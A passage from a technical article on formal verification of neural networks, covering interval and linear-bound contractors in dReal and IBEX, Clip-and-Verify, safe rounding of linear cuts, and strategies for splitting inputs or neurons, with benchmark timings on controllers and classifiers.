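| Parallel lines | 0.258 | ±0.5 | 24.2% |
| Tangent lines | 0.484 | ±0.5 | 1.6% |
| Tangent lines and interval contraction | 0.484 | ±0.184 | 0.6% |

The two methods complement each other because they lose different information. The linear bound keeps the dependence between the neurons but replaces each tanh with a line. Interval contraction drops that dependence but uses the exact tanh curve, which shows that neither neuron's value can be far below the other's.

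The combined box is only about 2% larger than the smallest box that contains every counterexample, so no sound contractor could shrink it much further. Its limits on x2 are exact, because y is 0.9 at x1 = 0.5 and x2 = ±0.184. The smallest x1 at any counterexample is 0.4847, where 2·tanh(x1) = 0.9. At the centre of the combined box, y is 0.912, so that point is a counterexample. At the centre of the box left by interval contraction alone, y is only 0.612.

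The same cut also proves true claims. For the claim y < 1, the linear bound requires any counterexample to have x1 ≥ 0.546. The box contains no such point, so the cut empties it. Accepting a whole box is the special case in which the cut removes everything.

Interval contraction may contribute less on larger networks. It removes nothing from the box for the version with six hidden neurons, whereas nearly the same linear cut still leaves 1.6% of the box.

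### Linear programs in interval solvers

Solver developers began to combine interval and linear reasoning before anyone applied them to neural networks. *Integrating ICP and LRA solvers for deciding nonlinear real arithmetic problems* (Gao, Ganai and colleagues, 2010) pairs ICP with a solver for linear real arithmetic (LRA). ICP searches for boxes that may satisfy the nonlinear constraints. The linear solver then either confirms a box or returns constraints that narrow the search. If each neuron has its own variables, the linear solver handles the network's weighted sums and ICP handles each tanh. The *ICPModule* in SMT-RAT, a toolbox for building SMT solvers, works similarly and calls other solvers on examples where ICP fails.

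IBEX, an open-source C++ library that dReal requires, uses linear programming inside the contractor. Its manual page *Contractors* describes a polytope hull contractor, which shrinks a box to the smallest box containing all of its points that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. The contractor solves two linear programs for each variable, one for the minimum and one for the maximum. The manual's example uses x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 on the box [−1, 1] × [−1, 1]. The contractor reduces x1 to [−1, 0], whereas interval contraction would leave the box unchanged.

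Nonlinear constraints first need a linear relaxation. IBEX has two built-in methods, one based on affine arithmetic and one called X-Taylor. Araya, Trombettoni and Neveu (2012), in *A Contractor Based on Convex Interval Taylor*, build the second from the value of a function at a corner of the box. If the corner has the smallest value of every variable, then:

```
f(x)  ≥  f(corner) + d_1 × (x_1 - corner_1) + ... + d_n × (x_n - corner_n)
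```

Each d_i is the lower end of an interval that contains the partial derivative of f with respect to x_i over the whole box. The inequality holds because x_i − corner_i is never negative. If the expansion started from the centre, the differences could have either sign, and the region would no longer be convex. Finding the best corner is NP-hard, but Araya and colleagues found that it was hardly better than a random one. They use a random corner and its opposite.

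On the two-neuron network with y ≥ 0.9, this relaxation is much looser than CROWN's. The derivative of y lies between 0.84 and 2 with respect to x1, and between −0.58 and 0.58 with respect to x2. The two corners and the linear programs raise the lower limit of x1 to 0.225 and cut x2 on one side, to 0.261 from the centre. They leave 21% of the box, compared with 1.6% for the tangent lines. However, X-Taylor narrows x2, which CROWN's bound can't do on this box.

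Araya and colleagues call the full contractor X-Newton. It repeats the relaxation and the linear programs until the box stops shrinking, and it can run interval contraction in between. They tested it on systems of equations, none of which was a neural network. On 24 systems with 3 to 60 variables, their best interval contractor solved 18 within 1,000 seconds each, and X-Newton solved all 24. The extra linear programs increased the solving time for some systems, by at most 39%. On one larger system, X-Newton reduced the time from 33,521 to 2,423 seconds.

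Linear contraction is now standard in IBEX. *Global Optimization based on Contractor Programming* (Ninin, 2015) describes a default optimiser that alternates the polytope hull with interval contraction until neither shrinks the box.

In dReal, users have to turn on the polytope contractor with the option `--polytope`. The option `--forall-polytope` does the same inside formulas that must hold for all values of some variables. The documentation describes `--polytope` only as "Use polytope contractor" and does not name the relaxation or explain when the option helps, so it is worth timing a small version of the problem with and without it. The encoding of the network affects both the tightness of the relaxation and the number of linear programs. If the network is one nested formula with six inputs, a polytope hull needs 12 linear programs for each box, but the relaxation has to enclose the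 whole network at once. If every neuron has its own variables, each relaxation covers a single tanh and is tighter, but a network with 101 variables needs up to 202 linear programs for each box.

### Clip-and-Verify

Clip-and-Verify extends alpha-beta-CROWN so that it shrinks boxes using the linear bounds it has already computed. The verifier normally discards these bounds after checking whether a box passes, but Zhou and colleagues keep the bound from each undecided box. The claim is proved on one side of the plane where that bound equals zero, so only the other side needs more work.

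The simpler version, relaxed clipping, applies the closed formula from above. Zhou and colleagues first cut the box in two, then clip each half with the bound inherited from the whole. The formula often removes more from a half because the inputs can compensate less for each other over a smaller range. In the example with 2·x1 + x2 ≥ 1.2, cutting at x2 = 0 eliminates the lower half, because x1 would have to be at least 0.6 there, which is outside the box.

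A smaller input box also tightens the bounds on hidden neurons. The verifier stores each neuron's linear bounds and evaluates them again on the smaller box, without a new pass through the network. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, with layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, a new pass could take 10 seconds per box, while re-evaluating the stored bounds took 0.3 seconds.

Relaxed clipping ignores the corners of the new box that violate the inequality. Complete clipping excludes them when it bounds a neuron. To find the minimum of a linear function a·x + c over the part of the box where g·x + h ≤ 0, it uses this fact for any number β ≥ 0:

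```
a·x + c  ≥  (a + β × g)·x + c + β × h
```

The right-hand side adds β times a quantity that is zero or negative, so it can't exceed the left-hand side. The right-hand side's minimum over the box is easy to compute, and the best β gives the exact answer. This minimum is piecewise linear in β, with breakpoints where some a_j + β·g_j is zero, so the verifier only has to sort and check these breakpoints.

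In the small example, x1 + x2 is at least −1 on the original box. Relaxed clipping raises this lower bound to 0.55, the sum of the two new lower limits. Complete clipping with β = 1 gives 0.7, which is exact.

When there are several inequalities, Zhou and colleagues optimise one β at a time, which always gives a valid bound but may not give the best one. For x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 on [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], a linear program gives x1 ≥ 0. Their procedure leaves the lower bound at −1, because the bound improves only if both β values change together. The loss of accuracy was small in their experiments, with an average error of 0.00085 against 0.0007 for the commercial solver Gurobi limited to ten iterations. A round took 0.0028 seconds, compared with 2.47 seconds for Gurobi.

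They tested clipping on three benchmarks from the annual competition: Lyapunov conditions for neural controllers (lsnc), the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, and networks used inside computer systems (nn4sys). The table gives the number of boxes and the total time for the properties each version proved:

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed, after the cut | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 million, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
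| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

Complete clipping removes 96% of the boxes on lsnc but cuts the time by only 27%. It examines about a twelfth as many boxes as relaxed clipping but spends about eleven times as long on each. On nn4sys, it saves too few boxes to make up for the extra work. The times without clipping come from the 2024 competition, so hardware differences may also affect the first column.

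Clipping made the largest difference on three harder control problems, each with a three-day time limit. Without clipping, the verifier solved none of them. For a quadrotor moving in a plane, relaxed clipping finished in 58 hours with 2.6 billion boxes, and complete clipping finished in 22 hours with 1.1 billion. For the same system with a larger region to verify, only complete clipping finished, after 29 hours. Clipping lets the verifier solve harder problems, but the number of inputs still limits it, since even complete clipping needed over a billion boxes on the first quadrotor problem.

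### CROWN bounds inside dReal

None of these tools uses CROWN bounds in dReal's loop. The 2010 method handles every tanh by interval contraction alone. IBEX's built-in relaxations treat a network like any other formula. Clip-and-Verify has the tight linear bounds, but it does not propagate the output constraint backward through each tanh. On the two-neuron network, its first clip would not shrink the interval for x2.

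IBEX offers a fairly direct way to make the connection, because its relaxation interface requires one function, which takes a box and adds linear inequalities to the linear program. A developer could run CROWN on the network inside that function and add the resulting bounds. The polytope hull would combine them with the other constraints, and interval contraction would follow as usual. For a single inequality, the closed formula could replace the linear programs.

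Such a solver might still process boxes slowly, because dReal's loop handles one box at a time. To bound thousands of boxes at once, as alpha-beta-CROWN does, it would need to collect many undecided boxes before each CROWN pass. The developer would also have to make every linear cut as strict as dReal's interval steps.

### Rounding a linear cut safely

IBEX's interval contractors round outwards, so rounding never makes them lose a counterexample. Linear programming solvers and most bound-propagation code do not round outwards, so a cut at 0.4844000 instead of 0.4843999 could remove the only counterexample. Moving each cut outward by a small fixed amount makes this error unlikely but does not rule it out.

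For linear programs, *Safe bounds in linear and mixed-integer programming* (Neumaier and Shcherbina, 2004) gives a repair that takes little computation. It uses interval arithmetic before and after the solver runs, so that no solution is lost. The repair relies on the same fact as complete clipping, which is that any weights β ≥ 0 give a valid bound. The solver therefore only has to supply the weights, and interval arithmetic computes the bound from them. Errors in the weights make the bound looser but never invalid.

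For instance, the weights that prove x1 ≥ 0 from x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 are 0.5 and 0.5. If the solver returns 0.5 and 0.4999, subtracting the weighted constraints from x1 leaves 0.0001·x1 − 0.0001·x2. The minimum of this function on [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] is −0.0002, so the proven bound is x1 ≥ −0.0002. According to Keil's *Verified Linear Programming*, computing such a bound takes order n² operations when every variable has finite limits. Araya and colleagues include this repair in X-Newton.

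Guilbeau, Hossain and colleagues, in *A Review of Computation of Mathematically Rigorous Bounds on Optima*, found sign errors in the formula as originally published after their branch-and-bound solver produced contradictions. On a small test problem whose true minimum was −18,000, the published formula gave a supposedly safe lower bound of about −3,023, while the corrected one gave −18,963. They recommend computing the bound directly in interval arithmetic, which is simpler and gives a tighter bound.

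Bound propagation needs similar care in three places:

1. For the line above a tanh, fix the slope s between 0 and 1 and treat it as exact. The smallest valid offset is the maximum of tanh(z) − s·z on the neuron's interval, which occurs at an endpoint or where tanh²(z) = 1 − s. Compute this maximum in interval arithmetic and round it up.
2. While substituting backwards, store every coefficient as a small interval rounded outwards, as DeepZ does in its forward pass. At the end, replace each interval by its midpoint and add the largest error this can cause on the box to the constant term.
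3. In the closed formula, round new lower limits down and new upper limits up.

Checking the finished cut with plain intervals can't replace these steps. In the two-neuron example, the solver would have to confirm that y < 0.9 wherever x1 is below 0.484. Interval evaluation only shows that y is at most about 1.51 there, so it can't confirm the cut.

*Proof Generation from Delta-Decisions* (2014) describes how to produce complete formal proofs automatically from the steps of a branch-and-prune solver. To produce proofs that another program can check, a combined solver would also have to record the lines and weights behind each linear cut, so that the checker could recompute the cut.

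### Proofs about the deployed network

Even a verifier that rounds perfectly proves claims only about the network as a real-valued function. The program that runs the network also rounds, and its result can depend on the order in which it adds numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that a verifier can bound the exact output correctly and still miss outputs that the deployed network produces.

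They demonstrated this with altered digit classifiers. One contains a neuron that computes 2^24 + 1 − 2^24. The result is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, where the 1 is lost, and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. This difference switches the network between normal and wrong answers, so its accuracy is 98.11% in one precision and 0.11% in the other. Three more networks depend on the order of addition. The hardest of these adds 512 ones, then adds a huge number, then subtracts it. The result is 512 in that order, but 0 if the huge number comes first.

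Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, including DeepZ, DeepPoly and two from the CROWN family. All eight missed the altered behaviour in the precision test and in the hardest ordering test. An older attack, which exploits numerical errors in optimisation solvers, succeeded against three verifiers that use such solvers. It failed against the verifiers based only on bound propagation wherever the test could run. This is another reason to repair the output of a linear program before using it to cut a box.

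dReal was not among the eight, but the argument applies to it as well, because outward rounding encloses the exact output and not every possible floating-point output. For an ordinary network, a margin far above the rounding error of the deployed program covers the difference. Someone who has to guard against a deliberately altered network needs to know exactly how the program computes. Bound propagation is sound for the deployed network if the order of operations is fixed and the verifier follows the same order, precision and rounding rules.

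## Choosing what to split

When contraction leaves a box undecided, the solver has to split the problem. It can split the interval of one input, which works well when there are few inputs. It can also divide the search into cases by the value that enters one neuron, which works well when only a few neurons make the bound loose.

### Cutting an input

Longest-edge bisection, dReal's default, halves the widest side of the box. Every side eventually shrinks, but the rule ignores how much each input matters. Its choice of side also depends on the units. A distance expressed in metres has a side 1,000 times wider than the same distance in kilometres, so the solver halves that side about ten more times before splitting the other inputs.

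ReluVal weights each side of the box by its influence on the output. Wang and colleagues first bound the derivative of the output with respect to every input over the whole box. They do this with a backward pass that starts from the last layer's weights and multiplies by the derivatives and weights of each earlier layer in turn. The derivative of a ReLU is 0 if its input is always negative, 1 if always positive, and the interval [0, 1] if it can be either. ReluVal then multiplies the largest possible derivative for each input by the width of that input's side and splits the input with the largest product. This product limits how far the output can move when only that input varies, and it does not depend on the input's units.

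The derivative bounds also provide a monotonicity test. If the derivative with respect to an input has the same sign everywhere in the box, the output is largest at one end of that input's interval and smallest at the other. ReluVal then replaces the interval with its two endpoints, so it never has to split that input.

On the two-neuron network y = tanh(x1 + x2) + tanh(x1 − x2), the derivative lies between 0.84 and 2 for x1 and between −0.58 and 0.58 for x2, so the influence rule alone cuts x1 twice before it cuts x2, the input that causes the overestimation. The monotonicity test corrects this. The derivative for x1 is always positive, so the solver sets x1 to 0.5 and cuts x2 at zero. For x2 in [0, 0.5], the first neuron's slope is at most 0.786 and the second's is at least 0.786, so y cannot increase with x2 and its largest value is 0.924, at x2 = 0. The other half is symmetric, so two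 pieces prove y < 1, compared with ten for interval evaluation alone. The upper bound on the derivative for x2 is exactly zero here, and outward rounding would make it slightly positive. The solver can allow for that by adding this small bound times the width of the x2 interval to the value at x2 = 0.

Wang and colleagues tested ReluVal on the five-input ACAS Xu networks against Reluplex, an earlier SMT solver for ReLU networks. These are some of the total times:

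| Property | Networks | Reluplex | ReluVal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | over 443,560 s | 14,603 s |
| 2 | 34 | 123,420 s | 117,243 s |
| 3 | 42 | 35,040 s | 19,019 s |
| 6 | 1 | 220,331 s | 47 s |
| 7 | 1 | over 86,400 s | 9,240 s |

The average speedup was about 200-fold, but it varied enormously and was almost zero on property 2. Most of the improvement over plain interval bisection came from the symbolic bounds. The influence rule reduced the average depth of the search tree by only 10.85% but cut the running time by up to 96%. A small reduction in depth can save this much time because the number of boxes doubles with each level. In a tree 40 levels deep, a 10.85% reduction removes 4.3 levels and divides the number of boxes by about 20. The monotonicity test saved another 17% of the time.

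These times are from 2018. Tools with linear bounds and clipping now get through the ACAS Xu benchmark in a few minutes.

### From inputs to neurons

ReluVal did much worse on a handwritten-digit classifier with 784 inputs. It proved 956 of 1,000 images safe when each pixel could change by 1 brightness level and 721 when each could change by 2, and the share proved safe fell quickly towards zero for larger changes. Halving one pixel's interval hardly changes the bound, and halving every pixel's interval once would create 2^784 subproblems, which is far too many to check.

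The same group therefore built Neurify, which splits on neurons. For each undecided ReLU, Wang and colleagues estimate how strongly its input affects the output, and split the most influential first. One case assumes the neuron's input is positive, and the other that it is zero or negative. A linear solver then checks whether either case can contain a counterexample.

Neurify was on average 20 times faster than ReluVal on ACAS Xu. It reduced the time for property 1 from 14,603 to 459 seconds. But this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of splitting, because Neurify also has tighter linear bounds, and Wang and colleagues credit those for the improvement on ACAS Xu.

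A separate experiment on three digit classifiers tested the new bounds with and without neuron splitting. With the new bounds but still splitting inputs, ReluVal settled 15% more cases on average. The full Neurify, which also splits neurons, settled up to 65% more than ReluVal. On a convolutional digit classifier, with changes of up to 5 levels per pixel, the new bounds alone left 58 of 100 images undecided, and adding neuron splitting reduced this to 12.

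The malware classifiers in the same study show that running time then depends on the number of ReLUs. All three networks have 545,334 inputs, though many of these stay fixed because the property only lets an app add permissions. With an hour for each of 500 cases, Neurify timed out on 21 cases for the network with 100 ReLUs, 41 for the one with 210 and 176 for the one with 400.

### What a neuron split does to the bounds

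Splitting a ReLU at zero eliminates its relaxation error, because the function is linear on each side. Linear relaxation gave the earlier max network, x + ReLU(y − x) with both inputs in [0, 1], an upper bound of 1.5. Splitting its one neuron lowers the bound to the exact maximum of 1, because the output is y if y − x is positive and x otherwise.

Input cuts approach this limit without reaching it. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, show that the neuron stays undecided however often the solver halves x towards 1. With y still in [0, 1], the upper bound on the output after k cuts is 1 + 1/(2^k + 1). The example is hard because the claim "the output is at most 1" has no margin. For the claim "at most 1.01", seven cuts are enough on that piece.

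A tanh neuron needs more than one cut because the curve bends on both sides of any cutting point. On [−3, 3], the two tangent lines that bound it are 0.645 apart. Cutting at zero and bounding each side with a chord and a midpoint tangent reduces the average gap to 0.41.

A split can also help later layers. Suppose the neuron's output, multiplied by 3, is the only input to a tanh neuron in the next layer. The second neuron's input interval is also about [−3, 3] before the split and about [0, 3] or [−3, 0] afterwards, so its average gap falls to 0.41 without a split of its own. In *DEEPSPLIT*, Henriksen and Lomuscio call this the indirect effect of a split, and the removal of the neuron's own error the direct effect. They score each neuron by the sum of the two effects. With this score, a new encoding of the splits and tighter bounds, their verifier was 10 to 100 times faster than the leading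 tools of 2021 and had 21 to 34% fewer timeouts. The same score can rank inputs, so a solver could compare splitting a neuron with splitting an input at every step.

The indirect effect appears only if the verifier recomputes the later intervals after each split. Many verifiers skip this to save time and update only the neuron they just split.

Henriksen and Lomuscio note that the search needs at most 2^N cases for a network with N ReLUs. Neurons whose sign is already fixed never need a split, so the exponent is the number of undecided neurons. More inputs increase this bound only if they leave more neurons undecided. For tanh, if k neurons each need s pieces to bring the error below the margin, the worst case is s^k combinations.

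### Picking the neuron and the cutting point

For smooth activations, a verifier must choose both which neuron to split and where to cut its interval. GenBaB, the part of alpha-beta-CROWN that handles general nonlinear functions, makes these choices separately. In *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) choose the cutting points in advance. For every pair of endpoints l and u on a fine grid, they find the point that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower bounding lines on the two sides, and store it in a table. Building the table took 55 seconds for tanh, and the verifier can reuse it for any number of properties of the same model.

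The midpoint can be a bad choice on a tanh curve. On [0, 6], with a chord below and a midpoint tangent above, the areas are:

| Cut | Area between the lines |
|---|---|
| None | 2.97 |
| At 3, the midpoint | 1.23 |
| At 1.5 | 0.48 |

Nearly all the curvature lies below 3, so the upper half of a midpoint cut was almost exact already.

To choose the neuron, GenBaB estimates what each possible split would do to the final bound:

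1. During the first bound-propagation pass, store linear bounds on every candidate neuron in terms of the network's inputs.
2. For each candidate, look up the cutting point and compute new lines for the two halves of its interval.
3. Update the bound on the output in terms of that neuron, starting from the layer just after it and using stored results for everything later.
4. Replace the neuron by its stored linear bounds from step 1, which leads straight to the inputs without passing through the earlier layers.
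5. Compute the estimated bound for both halves, and split the neuron that promises the largest improvement.

The shortcut in step 4 makes scoring many neurons practical. An older rule for ReLU networks stops one layer before the neuron and drops the remaining linear terms. During the search, GenBaB updates only the split neuron's interval and adds each case to the bound as a constraint with its own multiplier.

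Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on networks that classify small colour photographs. Each network has 3,072 inputs, and they allowed each pixel to change by 1/255 of its range. They removed the images that plain CROWN could prove and those where an attack found a counterexample, then kept up to 100 of the rest for each network. The table gives the number of images proved within 300 seconds. "Basic splitting" uses the older neuron rule and midpoint cuts.

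| Network | No splitting | Basic splitting | New neuron rule | New rule and table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh, 4 × 100 | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Tanh, 6 × 100 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Sigmoid, 4 × 100 | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Sine, 4 × 100 | 4 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
| GELU, 4 × 100 | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |

On the tanh networks, almost all of the improvement comes from choosing the right neuron to split, and the table of cutting points adds at most one verified image. Splitting at the midpoint may be good enough there because a perturbation of 1/255 keeps most intervals short. A controller with wide intervals might benefit more from the table, but these experiments did not include one.

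Splitting helped less on older tanh classifiers of handwritten digits. On a 6 × 100 network, GenBaB verified 65 of the first 100 images both with and without splitting, although attacks ruled out only 6 of the 100. Shi and colleagues think the initial bounds were too loose, possibly because these networks were not trained to be robust. If a hundred neurons each contribute a little to the error, removing one neuron's error barely tightens the bound.

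GenBaB also proved 22 of the 23 properties in a power-grid control benchmark that combines a network with sines, squares and products. The remaining property was false. Without splitting, it proved 16.

### Why thousands of pixels can be easier than six states

Verifiers prove properties of image classifiers with thousands of inputs but may fail on a small controller with six, because the controller's starting box is usually much larger. A perturbation of 1/255 per pixel is so small that most neurons in the classifier behave almost linearly over the whole box. A controller's property usually has to hold throughout its state space, where most neurons pass through their full range.

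One tanh neuron in the image classifier has weights whose absolute values add up to 20. Every input has a radius of 1/255, so the neuron's interval is 0.16 wide, and the gap between the lines is at most about 0.0025 if the interval lies on one side of zero. A tanh neuron in the controller has six weights whose absolute values add up to 3, and its inputs range over [−1, 1]. With no bias, its interval is [−3, 3] and the gap is 0.645, roughly 260 times as large.

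The image problem may therefore need few splits or none, and the solver can put them on the worst neurons. In the controller, nearly every neuron needs splitting, which creates a huge number of combinations. Splitting the six inputs instead narrows the ranges of all the neurons at once, but the box-count formula can still give millions of boxes or more.

Larger perturbations also make image problems harder, even when the number of inputs stays the same. Neurify checked a self-driving network with 30,000 inputs and 10,276 ReLUs on ten images, requiring the steering angle to stay within 30 degrees of the original. With a per-pixel bound of 1, it proved five of the ten cases. With a bound of 2, it proved one and found counterexamples for two, leaving seven undecided.

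The 2025 competition for neural-network verifiers covered both kinds of problem. Kaulen and colleagues list these benchmarks, among others:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Where the property must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | about 150,000 | 138 million | around an image, with one to all pixels changing |
| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 3.6 million | around an image |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | around an image |
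| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | on part of the state space |
| LSNC-ReLU | 6 | 275 | on rings between two levels of a Lyapunov function |
| cersyve | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | on the whole bounded state space |

Cersyve, a benchmark of safety certificates for controllers, differs from most other benchmarks in covering the whole state space, according to its designers. The table shows which problems the organisers considered suitable for a competition, with time limits of 100 seconds per image for CIFAR-100 and 116 seconds per property for ACAS Xu. It does not rank them by difficulty, and the overall scores combine results from many benchmarks. The billion-box quadrotor proof with clipping is a better indication of how hard control problems can be.

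Relusplitter, another benchmark in the competition, isolates the effect of undecided neurons. Its generator takes an existing network and property and rewrites the network so that it computes the same function but more ReLUs can have inputs of either sign. The property becomes harder to prove, although its inputs and claim are unchanged.

PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks, while CORA splits both at once. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the best tools are converging on linear bound propagation with branch-and-bound, run on GPUs.

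The effective number of inputs also depends on how the user writes the problem. One benchmark moves a camera along a single axis but gives each of the 5,376 pixel values its own interval, which discards the fact that they all depend on the camera's position. Another puts an image generator in front of an image-based aircraft controller. The combined network has four inputs, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for variations in the scene, so a solver can split these instead of the pixels. The proof then covers only images that the generator can produce.

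### Oblique cuts

A solver can also cut the input box at an angle. A neuron in the first hidden layer changes sign along a hyperplane, a flat surface in the input space. Cutting along that hyperplane divides the input region and fixes the neuron's sign on each side.

Hjort and Rezine's tool, DCut, does this for ReLUs in any layer. In later layers, the boundary is no longer flat, so DCut uses the neuron's lower and upper linear bounds. It creates one subproblem where the lower bound is positive, one where the upper bound is negative, and a third for the points in between, where the neuron stays undecided. For each subproblem, DCut rotates the coordinates so that one axis is perpendicular to the cut, then uses linear programs to find the smallest box around the region in the new coordinates. These programs contain only the inputs and the earlier cuts, so they stay small even for a large network.

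On ACAS Xu, DCut needed fewer subproblems than ReluVal in 93.53% of cases. In one case, DCut proved 64 subproblems and ReluVal proved 33,000. But DCut was faster in only 11.58% of cases, because its linear programs take so long to solve. DCut also uses Neurify's tighter bounds, so the smaller counts may not be due to oblique cuts alone. Hjort and Rezine did not compare DCut with alpha-beta-CROWN.

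Smooth networks gain less from oblique cuts because tanh is still curved on both sides of the cut. In the two-neuron network, interval evaluation needs 11 pieces to prove y < 1 when the range of x1 + x2 is repeatedly halved, one more than when x2 is cut.

*Hyperlyve* (Wayment, Yarbrough and colleagues, 2026) considers Lyapunov functions V that are ReLU networks with one hidden layer. It splits the state space along all the hidden neurons' hyperplanes from the start, which gives regions with flat sides, and V is linear on each. A linear function is smallest at a corner, so evaluating V at the corners is enough to check that it is positive. V's gradient is constant within a region, so the decrease condition there varies only through the system's own equations.

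The table compares Hyperlyve with alpha-beta-CROWN, with a limit of two hours. All the networks in it satisfy the Lyapunov conditions according to Hyperlyve.

| System | States | Neurons | Regions | Hyperlyve | alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1.2 s | 4.7 s |
| Cubic | 6 | 12 | 64 | 5.5 s | 29.2 s |
| Cubic | 10 | 20 | 1,024 | 115 s | 740 s |
| One oscillator | 2 | 10 | 55 | 2.0 s | 9.8 s |
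| Two oscillators | 4 | 80 | 876,655 | 1,519 s | timeout |

Hyperlyve was also faster on the networks that failed the conditions. For a 50-neuron network on the two-oscillator system, it found three counterexamples in 390 seconds. alpha-beta-CROWN was still searching after two hours and had explored 136 million nodes in the last part of the problem.

However, the two tools give different guarantees. Hyperlyve checks the decrease condition with an optimiser that samples each region and is certain to find the maximum only as the number of samples goes to infinity. A positive answer is therefore strong evidence that the condition holds, but not a proof. Replacing the optimiser with interval or linear bounds would make a positive answer a proof, but the check would probably take longer.

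The number of neuron cases that can occur depends on the number of inputs. Eighty ReLUs have 2^80, or about 10^24, combinations of signs, but with four inputs at most 1.67 million of them can occur, because 80 hyperplanes divide a four-dimensional space into at most that many regions. With ten inputs, the maximum rises to 1.9 trillion. The ten-state example above was manageable because it had only 20 neurons and 1,024 regions. Hyperlyve's approach does not apply directly to tanh networks, because they are not linear on any region.

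### A rule for choosing

The choice depends on how many boxes the box-count formula predicts for cutting the inputs and on k, the number of neurons the solver would have to split. For ReLUs, k is at most the number of neurons whose interval contains zero after one bound-propagation pass. For tanh, k can be found by multiplying the gap between each neuron's lines by the size of its coefficient in the backward pass, then counting how many of the largest products have to be removed before the bound proves the claim.

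Neuron splitting has the better worst case if 2^k is smaller than the predicted number of boxes. For a four-input problem that needs 160,000 boxes, the two methods break even at about 17 ReLUs. If every tanh neuron needs three pieces, 3^k replaces 2^k and the limit falls to about 10 neurons. Both counts are rough estimates, so a short trial of each method is worthwhile when they are close.

| Varying inputs | Starting box | Neurons to split | What to cut |
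|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about six | large | most of them | inputs, by influence, with the monotonicity test and clipping |
| Up to about six | small | a few | whichever estimate is lower |
| Dozens or more | small | up to a few dozen | neurons, with GenBaB's rule if they are smooth |
| Dozens or more | large | most of them | neither, until the problem is smaller |

In the last case, the user can prove the property on a smaller region, break the property into claims with fewer inputs, or retrain the network for tighter bounds. For a shallow ReLU network with few inputs, counting the regions between the neuron hyperplanes is also worthwhile, since visiting every region may take less time than either kind of split.

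## Running times of dReal and bound-propagation verifiers on the same problems

Three research groups have run dReal and a newer verifier on the same smooth networks, and a fourth has moved interval search to a graphics processor (GPU). On systems with two or three states, dReal finished many proofs but often took tens to thousands of times as long as the newer verifier. It completed no full proof for a system with four or more states. The newer verifiers did, but their running times also rose steeply with the number of states.

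### Systems with two or three states

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, trained neural controllers together with Lyapunov functions V for systems with 2 to 12 states. They then tried to prove that V decreases wherever it lies between two thresholds, c1 and c2, and that no trajectory with V ≤ c2 leaves the domain through its edge. Every trajectory that starts with V ≤ c2 then reaches the set where V ≤ c1 and stays there. Both dReal and alpha-beta-CROWN solved all six problems with two states:

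| System | dReal | alpha-beta-CROWN | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 39,265 s | 3.94 s | 9,966 |
| Pendulum, small torque | 1,709 s | 3.94 s | 434 |
| Pendulum, large torque | 1,480 s | 3.64 s | 406 |
| Double integrator | 359 s | 3.00 s | 120 |
| Path tracking, small torque | 142 s | 3.67 s | 39 |
| Path tracking, large torque | 114 s | 3.77 s | 30 |

Li and colleagues describe alpha-beta-CROWN's speedup over dReal as 40- to 10,000-fold, but their reported times give ratios as low as 30. Alpha-beta-CROWN's times barely change across problems, while dReal's vary by a factor of 345. Start-up probably takes up much of each three- or four-second alpha-beta-CROWN run, so the ratio depends mainly on how hard the problem is for dReal.

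The two solvers may not have done quite the same job, because alpha-beta-CROWN also adjusts the thresholds during the run. It looks for a counterexample in the undecided box with the worst bound. If it finds one, it raises c1 or lowers c2 just enough to exclude that point. The boxes it has proved stay proved, because the region only shrinks. Earlier work repeated the whole proof for each candidate threshold. Li and colleagues do not report whether dReal received the final thresholds or had to search for them. Such a search might explain a factor of ten in the running-time ratio, but it is unlikely to explain a factor of 10,000.

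The experiments in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* verify barrier functions instead of Lyapunov functions. The states where a barrier function B is at least zero must all lie inside the region that the user considers safe. The verifier must prove that B plus its rate of change is never negative on this set, which stops trajectories from leaving it. At an equilibrium inside the set, the rate of change is zero but B is positive, so the condition holds with a margin and the proof, unlike a Lyapunov proof, can cover the whole set.

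The verifier divides the state space into simplices instead of boxes. A simplex is a triangle for two states, a tetrahedron for three, and has n + 1 corners for n states. A linear bound reaches its minimum and maximum at corners, so finding both on a four-state simplex takes five evaluations. The verifier first checks whether the linear bounds prove the condition on a simplex, and then whether they prove a violation. If they prove neither, it splits the simplex at the midpoint of its longest edge and repeats the checks on both pieces.

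Such cuts can run at an angle to the axes, which should help because the condition couples several states. The experiments include no run with boxes, so they do not measure the benefit. But the standard way to divide an n-dimensional cube uses n! simplices, which is 24 with four states and 720 with six.

Four of the six benchmarks have no control input. Three of these have two states, and the fourth, an aircraft avoiding an obstacle, has three. The other two benchmarks do have control inputs: a simple planar system with two states and a cart-pole with four. All the networks use tanh:

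| Control input | Hidden layers | Regions | Time | Time per region | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.66 s | 1.2 ms | 635 s |
| no | 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.83 s | 1.6 ms | 1,820 s |
| no | 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25.4 s | 1.0 ms | timeout |
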